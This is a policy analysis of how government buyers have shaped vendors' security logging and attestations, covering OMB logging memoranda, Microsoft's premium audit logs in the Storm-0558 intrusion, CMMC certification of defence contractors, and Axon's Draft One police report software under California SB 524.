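In 2021 the White House set logging requirements that bound federal agencies but not their software vendors. The agencies had to meet the requirements with whatever logs their vendors chose to sell. The vendors had no incentive like the one certification gave health record vendors, who changed their products because doctors could not claim a subsidy without certified software.

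### The 2021 memorandum

The memorandum, *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021), is known as M-21-31. Young issued it as acting director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) after the SolarWinds breach, in which intruders reached federal networks through a software supplier. It ranked logs by their usefulness for detecting attacks and gave agencies three deadlines. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, later counted how many of 23 civilian agencies had met them.

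| Level | What the agency had to log | Deadline | Agencies at this level, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, not effective | Fell short on the most critical logs | none | 17 |
| 1, basic | The most critical logs | August 2022 | 3 |
| 2, intermediate | Also logs of intermediate importance | February 2023 | 0 |
| 3, advanced | Every log on the list | August 2023 | 3 |

Agencies had to keep most logs for 12 months in active storage, where staff could search them easily, and for 18 months in cheaper cold storage. They also had to check that logging was on and to set up an alert in case it stopped unexpectedly. Without the alert, an agency could mistake a gap in the logs for a period with no activity.

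Contractors writing software for an agency had to use a standard timestamp format and give each event an identifier. The agency was supposed to convert any timestamps in the wrong format. Companies selling ready-made products had no duties.

Even for the three agencies that succeeded, the memorandum mattered less than the table suggests. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023) identifies them as the Department of Agriculture, the Small Business Administration and the National Science Foundation. Officials at Agriculture and the Small Business Administration credited work they had begun before OMB issued the memorandum.

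The scoring was harsh, because an agency reached a level only when all its systems did. One agency had completed 98 percent of the requirements for the basic level and still counted as "not effective". But the agencies also struggled with money and storage. One was collecting 7 terabytes of logs a day and keeping them for a year, and it expected to need 70 terabytes a day to comply. If it kept those for the full 30 months, it would store about 25 times as much data. Another estimated that it would need more than nine years to comply unless it got enough money for extra contractors.

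In May 2026, GAO still listed all 19 of its recommendations to agencies about logging as open.

### A log sold as an extra

For agencies that used Microsoft's cloud, the most critical logs included its "Unified Audit Logs (w/ Advanced Audit Features)". Those features came with the more expensive licences, E5 for businesses and G5 for government. An agency on a cheaper licence apparently could not reach even the basic level without paying Microsoft more. The memorandum therefore increased demand for the premium product and put no pressure on Microsoft to include the logs in the standard one.

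One of the premium logs, MailItemsAccessed, recorded access to mailbox contents in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. Unlike a login record, it could show which application had opened the mail, and so reveal an intruder whose login looked genuine.

### How the State Department found the intruders

In May 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading other people's email in Exchange Online. The fullest account is *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts that investigated at the request of the Secretary of Homeland Security. The board describes the group as affiliated with the Chinese government and engaged in espionage.

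When a user signs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token signed with a secret key, and the mail service admits anyone who presents a valid token. Storm-0558 had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts and had meant to retire in 2021. A flaw in the mail service's checks let tokens signed with this key open business and government mailboxes too, so the group could forge a token for almost any Exchange Online account. It got into the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

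The State Department had bought G5 licences. Its security staff used MailItemsAccessed to list the applications that normally opened mail, then wrote rules that raised an alert when activity differed from that pattern. On 16 June one of these rules, which they called "Big Yellow Taxi", produced several alerts. The activity could have been innocent, and the rule had given false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft that day. By 19 June they knew that the intruders had entered six accounts, including those of people preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing.

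Microsoft assumed at first that the group had stolen passwords or compromised someone's device. It discovered the forged tokens on 26 June, ten days after State's report.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend federal networks, later checked whether the log was reliable. It could not forge tokens without the stolen key, so it generated its own tokens and used them to extract mail as the intruders had. It concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in MailItemsAccessed.

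CISA and the FBI described the discovery in a 12 July 2023 advisory, *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online*, without naming the State Department. The two agencies knew of no other log that would have revealed the activity, according to HealthITSecurity's *CISA Warns Critical Infrastructure of APT Actors Targeting Outlook Online*.

Agencies that bought the log would also have needed staff who could analyse it. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed MailItemsAccessed in detail because it is so large, and that smaller organisations would struggle to do so. State had spent three years learning what unusual mailbox access looked like. Yet in August 2023, two months after its staff caught the intruders, State was one of the 17 agencies at level 0. OMB's levels measured how much of a long list an agency had covered, and this was a poor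 guide to whether its staff could find an intruder.

### What customers on cheaper licences could not see

The Commerce Department learned of the intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft then activated G5 logging for the department, but the new log covered only activity from that point on. Microsoft's first reports dated the theft of Commerce's data to 21 June, but audit logs it provided later showed that the intruders already had access on 6 June.

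Microsoft told Commerce that some of its information came from logs available only to Microsoft's security teams. Commerce asked for these logs so that it could make its own assessment, but it received parts of its audit logs and a list of internet addresses to search for, which were not enough for a complete assessment. The British victims also had no premium logs, so Britain's National Cyber Security Centre could not verify what Microsoft said about earlier activity.

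The logging feature existed by 2021, when OMB put the advanced audit logs on its list. But Microsoft told Commerce that it had never collected the missing detailed records of the department's earlier mailbox activity, because Commerce did not have G5 licences at the time. *Increased security visibility through new Standard Logs in Microsoft Purview Audit* (arishojaswi, 2024), a post by a Microsoft employee, likewise describes 30 other logs as "previously generated only for" premium customers.

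A customer who buys an AI agent without requiring a particular log in the contract may be able to add that requirement after an incident, but by then the vendor may have no record of the incident to supply.

### From the premium tier to the standard one

CISA had objected to Microsoft's extra charge for security logs before the intrusion. In a July 2023 press release, CISA said that "over the past several years" its staff had identified several important security logs that cost extra under Microsoft's basic business licence, and that it had been working with the company for a year. After Microsoft disclosed the intrusion on 11 July, CISA officials told reporters they would work with Microsoft and other companies to provide security without additional fees, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

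On 19 July, Microsoft announced that it would move detailed logs of email access and more than 30 other types of log data from the premium version of its audit service, Purview Audit, to the standard version (Microsoft's *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*). It also promised to keep standard customers' logs for 180 days by default instead of 90.

Senator Ron Wyden answered "better late than never". He said Microsoft had an incentive to sell insecure products and then charge for security add-ons, and that the government should write standard security features into its contracts.

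Microsoft kept the premium version. According to *Richer log data 180 day retention for Purview Audit Standard* (2023), a post on a personal blog, premium customers still got one year of log retention by default, could pay to extend it to ten years, and had tools for judging the extent of a breach.

Microsoft had planned to begin extending the logs in September 2023, but first spent six months providing them to a pilot group of federal agencies. According to CISA, in February 2024 it began supplying them to every civilian agency that used Purview Audit, whatever its licence, and switching them on automatically. Some other customers waited longer. The Microsoft employee's post, dated 20 May 2024, still described the 30 logs as yet to reach standard customers.

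Some customers who were entitled to the new standard logs also had to change their audit settings to get them for every mailbox. Microsoft (2024) gave administrators two commands for this. The first reset a mailbox to the default audit settings. The second added MailItemsAccessed and another log while keeping any settings the customer had changed, but administrators who used it would also have to add future logs by hand.

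The Cyber Safety Review Board, reporting in March 2024 after the federal rollout had started, wanted the rest of the industry to follow. It wrote that charging extra for detailed security logs "should stop". It recommended that every access to a customer's business data, including access by the cloud company itself, produce a log that the customer can obtain without charge for at least six months. Microsoft's 180 days roughly matched that period but was well short of the 12 months of active storage in OMB's memorandum. An agency on the standard version therefore still had to copy its logs elsewhere before Microsoft deleted them.

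### Purchasing power or embarrassment?

The federal government is a very large customer of Microsoft, and the company did what federal officials had asked. But CISA attributed the change to a "collaborative partnership" and did not mention any contract term. OMB's memorandum had been in force for almost two years by then, and agencies that wanted the premium logs were still paying for them.

The timing suggests that Microsoft acted out of embarrassment. A year of talks had led to no public commitment, and then Microsoft made one eight days after disclosing the intrusion. Cimpanu (2023), in *Microsoft feels the heat, gives customers access to more cloud security logs*, read the decision the same way at the time. Microsoft also extended the offer to commercial customers, who had read the same news. If it had only wanted to satisfy the government, it could have made the logs free on government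 licences and kept charging everyone else.

The scandal probably determined when Microsoft acted, and the earlier talks probably influenced which logs it released. CISA had already worked out which logs defenders needed, which would help explain how Microsoft could announce a specific change so quickly. Nobody outside the company can confirm this, and both CISA and Microsoft had reasons to present the change as the result of cooperation.

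Purchasing did matter in another way, because the State Department had paid for the premium log, which provided evidence of the intrusion and showed what the log could do. If the department had chosen the cheaper licence, the intruders might have gone on reading its mail, and Microsoft would have had less reason to be embarrassed about its prices.

In 2023, federal agencies were in a weaker position than UNICEF was in its vaccine tenders. They had already moved their email to Microsoft, were buying licence by licence, and would have found changing provider slow and expensive. Wyden's proposal would have moved the demand to the time of purchase, when a buyer has more leverage.

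Other customers benefited far more from this requirement than from most of those in the earlier cases. Businesses that M-21-31 did not cover became entitled to the email-access log at no extra cost. But Microsoft only had to extend a log it already sold, so this result is weak evidence that similar pressure would make a vendor build a new one.

### The logs that Microsoft lacked

Microsoft also lacked the logs to determine how or when Storm-0558 had obtained the signing key, and it still did not know by the end of the board's review.

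In September 2023 Microsoft published a blog post saying that a system crash in 2021 had copied the key into a file, and that the group had probably taken it from there through an engineer's compromised account. Microsoft soon realised that it had not found any such file. It admitted this to the board in November but did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, after the board's repeated questions. Customers judging whether Microsoft's cloud was safe had therefore relied for six months on an explanation that Microsoft had no logs to support.

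Short log retention also left the start of the intrusion uncertain. Microsoft dated it to 15 May, but the board heard that this date depended on logs kept for the standard 30 days and that the intruders may have arrived earlier.

The September post implied that customers should look for signs of intrusion as far back as April 2021. Wes Miller, an analyst at Directions on Microsoft (2023), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, pointed out that those on the cheaper E3 licence could look back only to June 2023 and those on E5 only to September 2022. Customers would have had the earlier logs only if they had configured the premium service correctly before April 2021 or had been exporting their logs since then. The new 180-day period would have reached back only to March 2023.

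The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies log all access to their signing keys, and keep those logs while a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires. Most customers would not think to ask for this. A contract that covers only the customer's own users and data leaves out the vendor's internal systems, where this intrusion seems to have begun.

### The 2026 replacement

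OMB rescinded M-21-31 on 22 May 2026. In *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, Vought (2026) said the memo had improved agencies' basic capabilities, but that storing vast quantities of logs "without clear utility" was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) adds that agencies had needed new and advanced tools to make sense of the data.

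The new memorandum requires agencies to keep logs searchable for at least six months and retrievable for at least a year. Agencies will report the percentage of their systems at each level, so one old system no longer gives a whole department a rating of zero. Like its predecessor, the memorandum is addressed to agencies. It covers systems that companies run for an agency, but the agency remains responsible for getting the logs.

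The text is also inconsistent about how long logs must stay searchable. Its list of minimum requirements sets six months, but its scoring table requires only three months for the "advanced" level, the highest that agencies have a deadline to reach. An agency could therefore be rated advanced without meeting the minimum.

The old requirements ended immediately, but the new deadlines run from the publication of technical guidance that CISA was supposed to finish within 90 days, by 20 August. An analyst quoted by CyberScoop questioned how much harm might come from withdrawing the old rules before the new ones were fully in place.

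Vought's memorandum mentions AI as a tool for attackers and for analysing logs. Agencies must be able to tell which identity carried out an operation and which data it read, changed or destroyed. These general requirements would also apply to an AI agent's actions, but the memorandum does not require a record of the agent's instructions or of who approved its actions.

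## Security attestations from US federal contractors

The 2021 logging memorandum placed no duties on companies that sold ready-made software to federal agencies. In September 2022 OMB issued M-22-18, a memorandum that required these companies to vouch for how they built their products. The Defense Department was already relying on its contractors' word about the security of their networks. Officials later planned outside checks on both kinds of attestation, but by the summer of 2026 the government had dropped the software attestation programme and suspended most of the checks on defense contractors.

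### What software vendors signed

M-22-18 was another response to the SolarWinds breach. It let agencies use software only after the producer attested to following practices from the National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) Secure Software Development Framework. According to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by lawyers at Covington, "software" included operating systems, applications, cloud services and devices containing software. Older products were exempt until their next major version.

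A companion memorandum, M-23-16, clarified that the duty to attest fell on the producer of the finished product. If the producer could not attest, the agency had to ask OMB for an extension to keep using the product. A similar rule for AI agents would leave a gap, because the company selling an agent has often built it on another company's model, and the model's developer would not have to attest.

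Agencies had no common form until March 2024, 18 months after M-22-18. On it, the vendor's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, affirmed that the company:

- built the software in secure environments, with protections such as multifactor authentication and logging of access
- made a good-faith effort to keep its source code and outside components trustworthy
- kept records of where its code and components came from
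- used automated tools or similar methods to look for vulnerabilities, and had a process for dealing with them

The logging in the first item took place on the vendor's own development systems, so a vendor could truthfully sign the form for a product that had no audit trail.

The form also required no evidence. Suppose one vendor tests every code change with several tools and has its security team follow up each warning, while another runs a single basic scan before each release. Both can sign the form, and an agency comparing their signed forms would see no difference.

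In March 2024, CISA opened a repository where vendors could submit their forms and supporting documents, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. In January 2025, days before leaving office, President Biden ordered CISA to check a sample of the attestations against such documents. President Trump cancelled that plan in June, but agencies had to keep collecting attestations for the next seven months.

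### The White House makes the form optional

OMB rescinded both memoranda on 23 January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) called the attestation process "unproven and burdensome" and said it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Vought also argued that the process kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and ignored the risk from insecure hardware. Agencies may still use the form or require a list of a product's components, but they no longer have to do either.

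The complaint that the process was unproven is fair, because nobody had systematically compared what vendors said with what they did. But the administration had itself cancelled the plan that might have provided the proof.

SAFECode, an industry group for secure software development, disagreed that the form was a burden. It argued that any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements and have the evidence already, and that the form only required the company to say so. SAFECode's main concern had been that the form covered too few of NIST's recommended practices. It also valued having one form for the whole government. Agencies have few experts in software development, and if each writes its own requirements, vendors will have to prepare a different package for each.

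This defence is more persuasive because vendors might be expected to welcome the end of a federal form. However, it also implies that the form changed little at well-run companies. The form might have changed only companies with weak practices, and they could sign it without showing anyone evidence of what they did.

Vendors lost a single federal standard, as Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* points out. The law firm Wiley Rein's alert *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026) predicts that vendors will continue to see the attestation form in the short term, though some agencies might make less effort to obtain or verify security information. The alert also mentions an unfinished federal purchasing rule on software security. If the government had completed it, OMB could not have removed the requirement with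 a memorandum of less than two pages.

### Checking defence contractors' networks

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, buys from about 200,000 companies. Many of them hold controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Since 2016 a standard contract clause has made these companies meet 110 security requirements from a NIST publication, SP 800-171.

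Nine of the 110 requirements concern audit logging. A contractor must keep logs, trace each action to an individual user, raise an alert if logging fails, synchronise its clocks, protect the logs from tampering, and let only a few administrators manage them. It must also review the logs for suspicious activity, which the Orange Book's C2 class did not require. These requirements apply to the contractor's own computer systems, whatever it sells to the department.

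For several years the department mostly took contractors' compliance on trust. The DoD Inspector General then selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million for its *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019). The auditors set aside 17, mostly because the contract had expired or the company did not hold the relevant information on its own network. They found deficiencies at the remaining nine.

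The nine contractors' problems included weak passwords, missing multifactor authentication, unrepaired vulnerabilities, and failures to create and review reports of system activity. The sample was not random, so it can't provide a failure rate for the whole industry. But if most contractors had been complying, nine failures out of nine would have been unlikely.

The department's contracting offices had no process for verifying a company's security before awarding a contract, and they did not always know which contracts involved sensitive information. They also failed to mark some sensitive documents, so a contractor might not know it had anything to protect. In 2026, contractors were still complaining about inconsistent marking.

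From November 2020, companies bidding for new contracts had to report a security score. A company starts with 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for each security requirement it has not met, and the lowest possible score is −203. The rule covered only new contracts, and the DoD Inspector General warned in a 2022 audit that security problems at companies with existing contracts could go undetected.

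### Two false scores, or one and a false promise

The False Claims Act lets the government punish contractors for false statements about their security. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company with Army and Air Force contracts, reported a cybersecurity score of 104 in January 2021. According to the Justice Department, a consultant told the company in July 2022 that its score was −142. MORSECORP left the 104 in the Defense Department's system until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million.

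The two scores differ by 246 points on a scale that spans 313. An honest company can make mistakes in a first self-assessment, especially when its staff are new to the requirements, but leaving the old score in place for 11 months after learning of the error is much harder to excuse.

Pennsylvania State University agreed to pay $1.25 million in October 2024 over a different kind of statement, the dates by which it said it would meet all the requirements. It had reported that it did not yet meet them all, which the rules allowed. The Justice Department alleged that the university misrepresented the dates and did not carry out its plans to fix the problems. The settlement covered 15 contracts and subcontracts with the Defense Department and NASA and involved no finding of liability.

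An agency may accept a vendor's promise to add a missing log later. If the contract sets no date for testing the log, the agency may not learn that the vendor has stopped working on it.

As in the eClinicalWorks case, whistleblowers started both lawsuits. The government also opens a few investigations of its own. According to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' articles, the inspector general assisted five Justice Department investigations into cyber fraud between 2022 and November 2023. A contractor with a false score could reasonably expect nobody to notice unless an employee complained.

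Self-assessments can be unreliable even without fraud. The Cyber AB, the non-profit body that accredits assessors for the department's certification programme, had to meet the same 110 requirements. In *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026), a response to the department, it admitted that its self-assessments had been less rigorous than the outside assessments that followed. It blamed a conflict of interest. The staff who run a company's computers usually carry out the self-assessment, and any fault they report may look to their managers like poor work on their part.

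The Cyber AB has an interest in promoting outside assessment, but the admission is still useful because it describes a failure at an organisation that knew the rules unusually well. The same conflict would arise if the team running an AI agent had to tell its managers whether the agent's log was complete.

### How third-party assessment was supposed to work

The Defense Department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to check whether contractors were doing what their contracts already required. Companies complained about its complexity and cost, and the department simplified it in 2021. The department finished the main rule in October 2024 and began adding the requirements to contracts in November 2025.

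GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes three levels. The second splits in two, depending on whether the company's sensitive information is related to defence.

| Level | Requirements | Who assesses the company | Planned start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, basic contract information | 15 | The company, every year | November 2025 |
| 2, other sensitive information | 110 | The company, every three years | November 2025 |
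| 2, defence-related sensitive information | 110 | An accredited private assessor, every three years | November 2026 |
| 3, the most critical sensitive information | 134 | The Defense Department, every three years | November 2027 |

At every level the company must also affirm each year that it still complies, so third-party assessment reduces the department's reliance on self-attestation but doesn't end it. A company could pass in January, switch off a log in February, and affirm 11 months later that nothing had changed. The false affirmation would expose it to liability under the False Claims Act, but the next outside assessment would still be two years away.

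Before a private firm could certify contractors, the Defense Department's own assessors examined the firm's network against the same 110 requirements. The Cyber AB acknowledges that some applicants failed. These firms wanted to assess others as a business and knew they would be examined, so their failures are another reason to doubt the scores of companies that nobody had examined.

There is less evidence on what contractors did with their logs. The Cyber AB ranked logging and monitoring among the four kinds of control that had most improved its own security, provided that the organisation also automates its response to warnings. It also complained of "audit trail fatigue", because weekly log reviews and similar checks took a lot of staff time even with automation.

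Other customers would not necessarily have benefited from these controls. The Cyber AB set up a separate, expensive cloud environment for the department's information. A contractor that does the same can meet every requirement in that environment without changing the systems that hold its commercial customers' data.

### Too few assessors

GAO reports that official estimates of the cost of an assessment ranged from $4,042 to $117,768, depending on its type. About three-quarters of the department's suppliers are small businesses. For them, the cost could be large compared with the profit on a contract, and they had to pay it before knowing whether they would win it.

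By December 2025 the Cyber AB had authorised 92 assessment organisations, which drew on 633 certified assessors. GAO warned the following March that the department had no plan for a shortage. Officials said they had not documented such risks because the risks were outside the department's control, and that they could waive the requirement if necessary. GAO replied that frequent waivers could defeat the programme's purpose of verifying compliance.

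Experts interviewed in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) said in May that the programme needed thousands of assessors. By August it had more than 110 organisations and 1,100 certified individuals. About 2,000 contractors had earned a Level 2 certificate since early 2025, and more than 100,000 companies were expected to need one. At that average pace, certifying them all would take roughly 75 years.

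That calculation overstates the problem, because the number of assessors was growing quickly and a company would have needed the certificate only when it won a contract that required one. The Cyber AB expected to have enough assessors by the end of 2028, when the department had planned to finish introducing the programme. Even then, each of the 110 organisations would have had to assess about 300 companies a year to cover every company once every three years.

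### The suspension of July 2026

On 13 July 2026 the department suspended the third-party requirement, four months before it was due to start. DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2* reports that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said small and medium-sized companies could not all obtain certificates by the November date. She also cited Small Business Administration figures that put the cost to those companies at more than $7 billion a year.

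The $7 billion figure is higher than official estimates suggest. If 100,000 companies each paid the highest official estimate, $117,768, once every three years, the total would be about $3.9 billion a year. Either real assessments cost much more than the department had estimated, or the $7 billion includes security work that contracts had required since 2016. If it includes that work, part of the supposed cost of certification is the cost of work companies had already promised to do.

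Self-assessment remains mandatory. The Department of War's official announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), says the department will also carry out "select government-led assessments" during the suspension. The 2016 clause still requires contractors to protect sensitive information.

The department then asked companies for their views and received more than 1,100 responses. Davies said more than half supported the pause (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). One supporter was the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), whose members sold the government more than $170 billion of goods and services in fiscal 2025. Since the respondents were mostly companies that would have had to pay for the assessments, their support is weak evidence about whether the assessments would have worked. Assessors asked how the department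 would now verify that its suppliers were following the rules, and Davies conceded that it did not yet have an answer.

Davies also criticised CMMC for checking security at a single point in time, even though threats change constantly. This is a sound objection to a certificate that lasts three years, but it applies equally to the self-assessments the department kept. Continuous checking would require contractors to send evidence regularly and someone outside the company to examine it. The department would then face its staffing problem again, unless it could automate much of the work.

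*Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on two surveys of defence contractors in August. Contractors had become more confident in their compliance, but their ability to prove it had not kept up. Kiteworks and CyberSheath, the companies behind the surveys, sell compliance products and services, so they have an interest in such a finding. But it fits the earlier audits and suggests that reported scores could rise during the suspension without any improvement in security.

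A task force was to report within 60 days. Davies promised to publish the report and did not rule out cancelling the programme. By late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to deal with the programme's long-standing problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

### How a buyer withdraws a requirement

The software form depended on OMB memoranda, so a new budget director could remove it by issuing another memorandum. Officials stopped CMMC's third-party assessment in a single day without repealing the regulations behind it, although CMMC had seemed much harder to remove than the form. Congress had ordered the Defense Department to develop a framework of this kind, and the department had spent years turning it into formal regulations.

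The department could withdraw the requirement through its contracting officers because a buyer requirement takes effect through individual contracts. It told them to leave the requirement out of new contracts. According to Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II*, they also had to amend open tenders and remove the requirement from existing contracts, either before the next renewal or at the next routine modification. Signed contracts did not protect the requirement, because the buyer could waive a term that existed for its own benefit and few vendors would object.

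The change most hurt those who had acted early. About 2,000 contractors had paid for certificates that the department no longer required, and assessment firms had invested in a market that might disappear. Davies said the money contractors had spent on security was not wasted. That is reasonable about the security itself, but a competitor that had put off the assessment saved the fee and could still bid.

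DefenseScoop notes that some vendors delayed preparing partly because the programme took so many years to start. The suspension rewarded them for waiting. When the department next announces a security requirement with a deadline several years away, its suppliers will have good reason to wait again, and some of the assessors it needs may have moved to other work.

UNICEF, by contrast, kept requiring vaccine monitor labels in its tenders even when manufacturers complied late. Its task was also much easier, because suppliers did not have to wait for one of a hundred accredited firms to inspect the labels.

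Since officials changed the two US programmes, software vendors no longer have to submit security attestations, which the government had never tested. Defence contractors still have to submit theirs, but most no longer face a deadline for an outside check, even though the department has evidence from its own auditors that such attestations are often wrong.

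## Police report-writing software and how cities buy AI

The federal agencies that paid for Microsoft's logs or collected security attestations wanted the information, but a police department buying AI may have reason to want less of it, because defence lawyers and journalists can use the department's records against it. Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to US police, sells Draft One, which turns the cameras' audio into a draft police report. Until December 2025, departments had no way to keep the software's original draft.

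### What Draft One kept and discarded

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2025), dated 14 May, takes an officer through these steps:

1. The officer selects one or more recordings, which Axon has already transcribed.
2. The officer enters the type of incident, the severity of any charge, and whether there was an arrest.
3. If the department allows it, the officer speaks into a microphone to add details.
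4. The software writes a narrative of roughly 200 to 800 words, with bracketed gaps where the audio lacked information.
5. The officer edits the text, types his or her name under a statement that it is accurate, and either submits it through Axon's records system or pastes it into another company's.

The software logged three kinds of event: a request for a draft, a signature under the statement, and a change to the department's settings. The entry for a request gave the user, the recordings, the type of incident and whether the officer had added narration. A supervisor could use these entries to catch an officer who was refused a draft for a blocked type of incident and then relabelled the incident to get one.

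But the log contained none of the text, and Axon did not store the officer's narration. If the department used another company's records system, the draft existed only in a browser tab and was lost when the officer closed the tab.

Suppose the final report says "the subject made a threatening gesture". Draft One works only from audio, so the model may have guessed this from raised voices. Or the officer may have added it while editing, or mentioned it in narration that the model then used in the draft. The log shows whether the officer narrated anything, but not what they said. If it shows no narration, an outsider can rule out narration as the source but can't choose between the other two explanations. If it shows some, all three remain possible, because the officer may have narrated something else. The video might show whether the subject made the gesture, but not how the claim got into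 the report. As in Zhao's proof about the missing email, an outsider can't distinguish between explanations that would leave identical records.

The signature was also a weak record. An officer could copy up to half the draft, 250 characters at a time, before the software asked for a signature. The log would then show a draft request but no signature, just as it would if the officer had abandoned the draft.

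### The 2025 investigation

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published an investigation of Draft One in July 2025. It sent public records requests to dozens of police agencies and reviewed the reports, emails, purchase documents, policies and software settings they released, along with Axon's manuals. The EFF concluded that there was "no meaningful way to audit Draft One usage", even for a police chief.

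At a recorded roundtable, someone asked Axon's senior product manager for generative AI whether a police department could later see which parts of a report the company's software had written. He said Axon did not store the original draft, "and that's by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for its customers and for attorneys' offices. Another Axon official added that nobody expects an officer using a word processor to save every draft.

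EFF replied that a word processor's drafts all come from one author, whereas a Draft One report has two. That objection to the comparison seems right to me, though Axon was reasonably concerned about copies of police reports "floating around" outside a department's own records system. Axon could have addressed that concern by sending the draft to that system instead of discarding it.

EFF reported that departments apparently could not export a list of all the officers who had used Draft One. This was out of date, because Axon's May guide had already explained how to produce one for Axon Evidence, the company's evidence system. That list did not cover reports written in Axon's records system. EFF is also not neutral, since it opposes any police use of AI to write reports. Its main finding is still sound, because it rests on Axon's manuals and an Axon manager's explanation, and because a list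 of users does not show who wrote each sentence.

Whether police could find the reports written with Draft One depended on a setting that adds a disclosure to each report. Palm Beach County's sheriff required the disclosure at the end of each report, and a clerk who searched for the product's name found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, did not require it and told EFF that they could not list their Draft One reports. In Frederick, Colorado, a sergeant noted that the police could find the reports while the automatic disclosure was on, but not after they turned it off (EFF's guide to requesting the records reproduces many of these documents).

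When a journalist asked Frederick for its Draft One reports in August 2024, the department asked Axon how to find them. Axon first said staff would have to check each user's audit trail, as this "wasn't a scenario we anticipated needing to make easy". It then disclosed that it tracked the department's Draft One reports internally, and sent a list. The department could get this record only by asking Axon.

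Axon could also compare drafts with finished reports. Its *FAQ* (June 2025) describes a programme in which a language model examined officers' changes to their drafts, removed personal details and summarised the edits to help Axon improve the product. Axon could keep the summaries for up to seven years. Departments could opt out, and the *FAQ* does not specify how long the drafts themselves were kept. But the programme suggests that the obstacle to keeping first drafts was not technical.

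### A buyer with reasons not to keep the record

A police chief could compare saved drafts with the submitted reports to see whether officers were submitting drafts almost unchanged or correcting the same error every week. The chief could also check whether the product was worth buying. The only randomised trial of whether such software saves officers time found no measurable difference, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis of the bill discussed below.

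The same draft could help a defendant, because US prosecutors have to give the defence evidence that favours the accused. A draft might qualify if it contains a serious error or if the officer signed it without correcting it. Journalists can also request records, and each request takes staff time. "We love having new toys until the public gets wind of them," an administrator in Frederick wrote to Axon after one such request.

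A department that never receives the draft avoids these problems without having to destroy anything. The drug laboratories switched off audit trails that their vendors had supplied, whereas Axon left out the record and presented its absence as a benefit to the customer. If other departments also see this as a benefit, competition between vendors will produce fewer records, and stronger purchasing power will reduce them further.

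The manager's remark is evidence of what Axon thought its customers wanted, which may not be what they had asked for. Departments also differ in what they disclose. Palm Beach chose the disclosure that made its reports easy to find. But *Police depts. are quietly disabling AI report safeguards* (2025), a Marketplace interview with the journalist Tekendra Parmar about his reporting for *Mother Jones*, describes many departments trying Draft One without disclosing their use of AI, despite Axon's safeguards.

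Those safeguards are mostly optional. A department can make the software insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, which the officer must find and delete before submitting the report. It can also require officers to change a minimum share of the words, set between 10 and 40 percent. Deleting or moving words counts towards the total, so an officer could meet the lowest threshold by cutting a paragraph without correcting anything.

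Prosecutors have different interests from the police because they have to defend the reports in court. The district attorney in Santa Clara County, California, suggested that police disclose the use of Draft One in each report, but the police in Campbell started using it before Axon had finished the disclosure feature. In King County, Washington, prosecutors refused to accept any narrative written with AI. They had received one that mentioned an officer who wasn't at the scene, according to Techdirt's *Prosecutors In Washington State Tell Cops They'd Better Not Be Using AI*. Neither office was buying the software, but a police department gains little from a report that its prosecutor won't accept.

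### California requires the first draft

The demand for a record eventually came from public defenders, who would use it against the police. The California Public Defenders Association sponsored Senate Bill 524. In a statement published by California Senate District 7, the office of the bill's author, the association's director, Kate Chatfield, argued that police narratives too often become "the default truth" even when they contain errors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 10 October 2025, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

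Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 524*, an entry in a database of AI laws, a police agency whose officers use AI to write a report must:

- name the program in the report and state that AI wrote all or part of it
- have the officer sign that the facts are true
- keep the first draft, meaning the first version "produced solely by artificial intelligence", for as long as it keeps the report
- keep an audit trail for the same period that identifies the user and any footage the software drew on

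The bill's author, Senator Jesse Arreguín, told legislators that the footer, the program's name and the audit trail were "already features built into products". He was largely right about Axon's Draft One. Only the requirement to keep the first draft went beyond what Axon sold, and EFF pointed out in July that using Draft One unchanged would be unlawful if the bill passed.

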